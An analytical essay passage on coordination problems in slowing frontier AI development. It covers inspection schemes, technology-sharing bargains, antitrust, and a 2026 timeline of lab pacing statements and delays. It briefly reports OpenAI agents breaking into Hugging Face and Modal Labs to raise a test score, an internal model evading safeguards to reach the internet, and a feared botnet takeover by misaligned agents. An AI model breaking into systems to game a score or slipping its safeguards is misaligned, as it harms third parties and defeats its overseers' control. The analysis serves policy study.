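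Large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses a detection threshold equal to the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The figure is based on a single analysis, and the survey barely examines active concealment. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block inspection before technical limits do.

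Research is harder to monitor than hardware, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on it. Some would search for covert projects, while others would monitor high-risk organisations, check how declared chips are used or limit the spread of dangerous knowledge. The paper ranks these methods by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is better evidence that inspectors would have options than that the options would work.

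Gan's model leaves out another drawback of inspection. The access that proves a country is complying can also reveal its military or commercial secrets, so a government may refuse inspection even when it intends to comply.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could instead give a laggard less reason to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which the leading country shares some of its AI discoveries and the laggard, in return, gives up its own attempt to reach transformative AI. The bargain is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

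In this model, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and the leader no longer risks being overtaken. Accidents are also rarer, because the laggard uses only technology the leader has already tested.

When the stakes are high and ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing.

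Sharing technology with a laggard can persuade it to stop racing when paying it cash would fail. With cash payments, the gap would widen until the leader could safely stop paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that a technology-sharing deal can sometimes hold even if one side cannot observe the other's research.

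They compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. The treaty is one reason, and the alliances that protect many of these countries are another. Some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to do so.

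For AI, the main drawback is that the bargain removes one competitor without slowing the other. The leader could use the reduced pressure to be more careful, but the deal doesn't require it to. A laggard that fears domination would also have to accept that its rival will win the race. The United States currently does the opposite of sharing, using export controls to keep technology from China. If those controls widen the gap, Washington will have less reason to offer a deal.

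### Competition law

Competition law can penalise an agreement that would let rivals slow down without falling behind one another. When rival companies agree to produce less, customers usually pay more or get worse products, and a joint slowdown in AI looks much like such a cartel. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

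According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. But a company that slows down alone is exposed to its rivals, and regulation depends on politicians. The kind of restraint *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes might be lawful, because each firm only responds to what it sees the other do, and American courts generally require proof of an agreement. However, companies that try to reassure each other in public may create evidence of an agreement.

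Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between companies, "or at least enable" them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since established companies could use safety rules to protect their profits or keep out new competitors. Gan would distinguish agreements on the pace of research and on safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model doesn't prove an exemption harmless. A narrow exemption that required a government official to be present would remove much of the legal risk without letting the companies discuss prices.

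### Could a few people simply agree?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why a pause in AI development would be hard to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Grace thinks they could probably arrange a pause and a way to verify it if they jointly decided they wanted one. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace asks whether anyone has established that he won't talk or that the four have nothing he wants.

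Readers replying to *an easy coordination problem* gave several reasons why it might not be easy. One argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their power only as long as their companies make progress. That objection applies less to Xi Jinping, whose power depends little on AI. Another reader said that chief executives control their companies less fully than they like people to think.

A third reader suggested that rivals might prefer a gamble to sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI could each prefer a 49% chance of taking over the world, with a 2% chance of destroying it, to guaranteed control of half. That would take an extreme desire for control. If a company values total control at 1, defeat at 0 and the world's destruction at −9, the gamble is worth 0.31, so the company would prefer it only if it valued control of half the world at less than 0.31.

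Another reader thought that, without a mass movement strong enough to challenge them, the people in charge would stop only if they came to fear what they were building.

The most damaging objection to Grace's suggestion is that executives depend on boards and investors for their power. A board could replace an executive who paused, and investors could move their money to a competitor. But this also gives executives a reason to seek a rule that binds everyone, because replacing an executive would not then free the company to speed up. Grace is right that they could have tried harder, so their failure to reach an agreement is weak evidence that none was possible.

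### Rivals who reason alike

A more speculative argument for restraint doesn't depend on inspections or promises. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed what he called superrationality, the idea that people who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same decision, and should therefore choose as if deciding for all of them. By this reasoning, two perfectly similar players in a prisoner's dilemma would both cooperate, because they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating.

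The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a player thinks the rival will make the same choice with probability *s*. With the payoffs in the first section, cooperating is worth 3*s* and defecting is worth 2*s* + 4(1 − *s*), so cooperation is better if *s* is above 80%. In the stag hunt, the threshold is 60%.

Many decision theorists reject the argument because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. On their view, a choice to cooperate may be good evidence that the rival will cooperate too, but however similar the players are, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma brings a higher payoff whatever the rival has decided.

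Even those who accept the principle may doubt that it applies to AI developers. The leaders of these companies hold very different views of P(doom), and a company in the lead faces a different decision from one that is behind. Boards, investors and governments also influence what a company does, so a rival can't predict it just from knowing how the chief executive thinks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would need to be more than 80% sure that its rival reasons the same way, and few have reason to be. Conditional promises and inspections are more practical because they let each side respond to what the other does, even if the two reason in completely different ways.

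## What happened when leading developers called for a slowdown in 2026?

Conditional promises and inspections are supposed to let a company hold back without trusting its rivals. In 2026 the leading American developers began to try both. Their attempts give some evidence about premise 4, that our restraint would not make the rival hold back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

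### A request for brakes

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. But Anthropic decided against pausing alone. Quartz (2026) quotes its explanation that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos, and that the temptation to cheat is enormous because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

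Anthropic wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. No company could arrange this by itself, so the statement did not commit Anthropic to anything. Anthropic also wrote that nuclear arms inspection regimes like the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, and "we don't have that long", in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

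Some observers in China doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that days earlier the company had reportedly filed for a share offering that would value it at nearly $1 trillion. The suspicion matters for premise 4 even if it was unfair, because a rival that sees a call for restraint as marketing has no reason to hold back in return.

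In July, OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents during a cybersecurity test. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the cloud company Modal Labs to get a higher score. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused without any agreement with its rivals, although it was responding to its own accident and not trying to set an example.

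On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said the world lacked these tools, and they didn't ask anyone to start pacing.

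OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly cautious terms. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Others thought that point had come. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting each company's past promise to stop if its AI became too dangerous. Anthropic's promise dated from 2023, and the company had replaced it in February. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be working on capabilities. He thought the developers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger was already severe and each laboratory that stopped would make it easier for the next to stop.

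Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, reports both appeals. He did not think things had gone as far as Irving believed, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Irving also said that the case for stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the companies instead saw their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage (*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

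### Nine hours in September

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

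*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the responses to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work. Each endorsed a general direction, but none promised that day to train a model later or more slowly.

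Amodei's plan had three steps, and only the first did not depend on anyone else.

| Step | Who had to act | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like that of employees | Each frontier developer | Nothing, for Anthropic, which committed at once |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries | Agreement among rivals, and government help with the legal obstacles |
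| Global coordination | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian governments | China's consent and a way to verify compliance |

Anthropic's one unconditional step was about openness, while both steps that would have limited speed depended on other people. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but Anthropic had not yet made one.

Amodei also limited the second step to the length of the democracies' lead over China. On the estimates given earlier, the American companies could slow down for several months if they acted together. A company acting alone could slow down for less time, because its nearest rivals are American, and CA23 expected Anthropic to lead them by less than a month. The lead over China therefore can't explain why a company slows down by days when the American companies together could slow down by months.

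For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them from easiest to hardest. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing on testing models before release would be harder, and limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", just as Cold War limits on missiles left each side with its deterrent.

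### Who should set the pace?

That night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. The challenge was fair, since the companies had said the danger was urgent, but it left out the collective action problem they faced.

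Altman accepted part of the challenge. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Sacks was far from the only one suspicious of the companies. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley both warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Businesses that used cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, worried that Washington might restrict these models if China refused to slow down, because most of the best ones were Chinese. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

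*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry decide. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote. But he thought every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf wanted the government to regulate the companies, hold them liable for harm, and rely less on their help in designing the rules.

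Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would work. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are severe. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator who had the same skills as Anthropic's staff and worked in the same office for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the fraudulent energy company Enron.

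Amodei named METR, which Joe Benton joined when he left Anthropic's safety team, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics pointed to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a report with the nonprofit Redwood Research that was damaging to OpenAI, so it can embarrass a developer. This is weaker evidence of how it would treat Anthropic, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would remove that power, and Amodei asked governments to impose this requirement on other developers.

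### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

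1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

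The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits the speed of AI development. A company could follow all of them and still train larger models as fast as it could buy chips, unless its own board decided that a problem was serious enough to justify stopping. The third layer is also weaker than Amodei's first step, because it does not require companies to give outside auditors a desk in the building or access to unreleased models. The regular meetings might matter more in the long run if they gave the companies a place to negotiate limits with the government's approval.

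The signatories and the government disagreed about what the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent and persistent. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

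Washington and Beijing took a smaller step that month when the White House announced, during a Chinese state visit, a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. In a footnote to his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the plan for further cooperation. A hotline could reduce the chance that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. But each side chooses what to report, so the hotline can't show that either is slowing its AI development.

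### Anthropic's speed limit

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed that US law should contain at least five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
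- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A regulator could extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or use of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

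Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. These terms make the proposal harder to dismiss as regulatory capture, since an industry seeking protection would normally want one national rule and less liability. They don't address Sacks's complaint that a slowdown could preserve the leading developers' advantage.

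This time Amodei also announced actions that affected speed. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work was not ready by January. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

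A 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Its effect depends on how quickly one model can build the next. If each model does all the work of building its successor and takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens each cycle by about 16%. If it takes 14 days, the wait doubles the cycle. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. At that rate, the wait would make each cycle 15 times as long.

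These figures are upper limits, because older models could keep working during the wait. By these figures, the rule slows Anthropic little now and would slow it most if self-improvement took off. That is also when the company would be most tempted to abandon a voluntary experiment.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, proposing shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. On 18 November it had published a new safety framework covering the whole life of a model. Four days later, according to the technology news site InfoQ, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of AI capability. Companies would need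 a common measure before they could agree on a limit, since otherwise each could choose the test on which its own models looked least advanced.

### Did anyone slow down?

By early December, the two companies had made five changes that slowed some part of their work:

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused model training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
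| Early September | OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model | It wanted stronger safeguards, especially against cyberattacks |
| September | OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models | An internal model had evaded safeguards to reach the internet |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Its safety and security work was not ready |
| November | Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait | It wanted to prevent uncontrolled self-improvement |

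*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported the Astra delay two days after Amodei's first essay, along with Altman's remark to employees that OpenAI was considering a slower pace. Three of the five changes therefore began at OpenAI, the company that Anthropic's staff most distrusted. At least two of those three followed security failures, which any company might have had to deal with before safely continuing.

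The delays were also small compared with the pace of the field. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate their effects. In the model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues and the later run can use what the company learns in the meantime.

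The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are all the middle of wide ranges and depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed. But even if the true effects were several times as large, Anthropic's voluntary steps would use up only part of a six-month lead over China.

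Meanwhile OpenAI kept releasing new models. By November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had tested a later version of the postponed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for its article *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

There was no sign of a slowdown in spending either. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, even as Altman postponed its share offering so that the company could make safety decisions with more confidence. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027. Investment on that scale suggests that investors did not expect a long pause, but it is poor evidence about decisions made that autumn, because companies commit to data centres years in advance.

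The clearest change in practice was in the use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. For OpenAI, the evidence is Altman's September promise to do the same. Anthropic also acknowledged that OpenAI had started that summer to assess the risks of its internal training and deployment, before Amodei proposed requiring this by law.

### Did rivals hold back in return?

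The events contradict the broad claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI paused training in July and remained one of the leading developers. Investors also did not punish Anthropic for its delay. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before. AI stocks had fallen in September, when investors feared an industry-wide slowdown, so they may have judged that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic very little.

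Premise 4 is a narrower claim, and the evidence on it is mixed. OpenAI agreed to match embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's proposal, and it answered the second essay within hours. These steps required little sacrifice, and a race to the top should spread such practices most easily. Steps that required more sacrifice spread more slowly. Anthropic did not announce a training delay of its own until four months after OpenAI's July pause, and by then it was ahead. Karpf had described it in September as the company winning the race. Even its November delay may owe nothing to OpenAI's example, since both companies had seen the same break-in and faced the same pressure from employees and politicians.

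Nobody tested whether a rival would exploit a long pause, which was Anthropic's worry in June. A company can accept a delay of a few days without knowing what its competitors will do. To stop for a year, it would have to be much more confident that they would stop too, or much more afraid of its own models.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns China. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody there was similarly alarmed, and the hotline gives neither country a reason to slow down. But Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress, whatever Beijing intends. *America First*, a Substack essay, argues that tools for pacing American laboratories would probably also slow open models in the rest of the world, though it calls this speculation.

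Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose a much harder test of premise 4. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would require a deal with China. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would use up part of the American lead, but the United States would learn something about China's response that it can't learn from a delay of two or three days.
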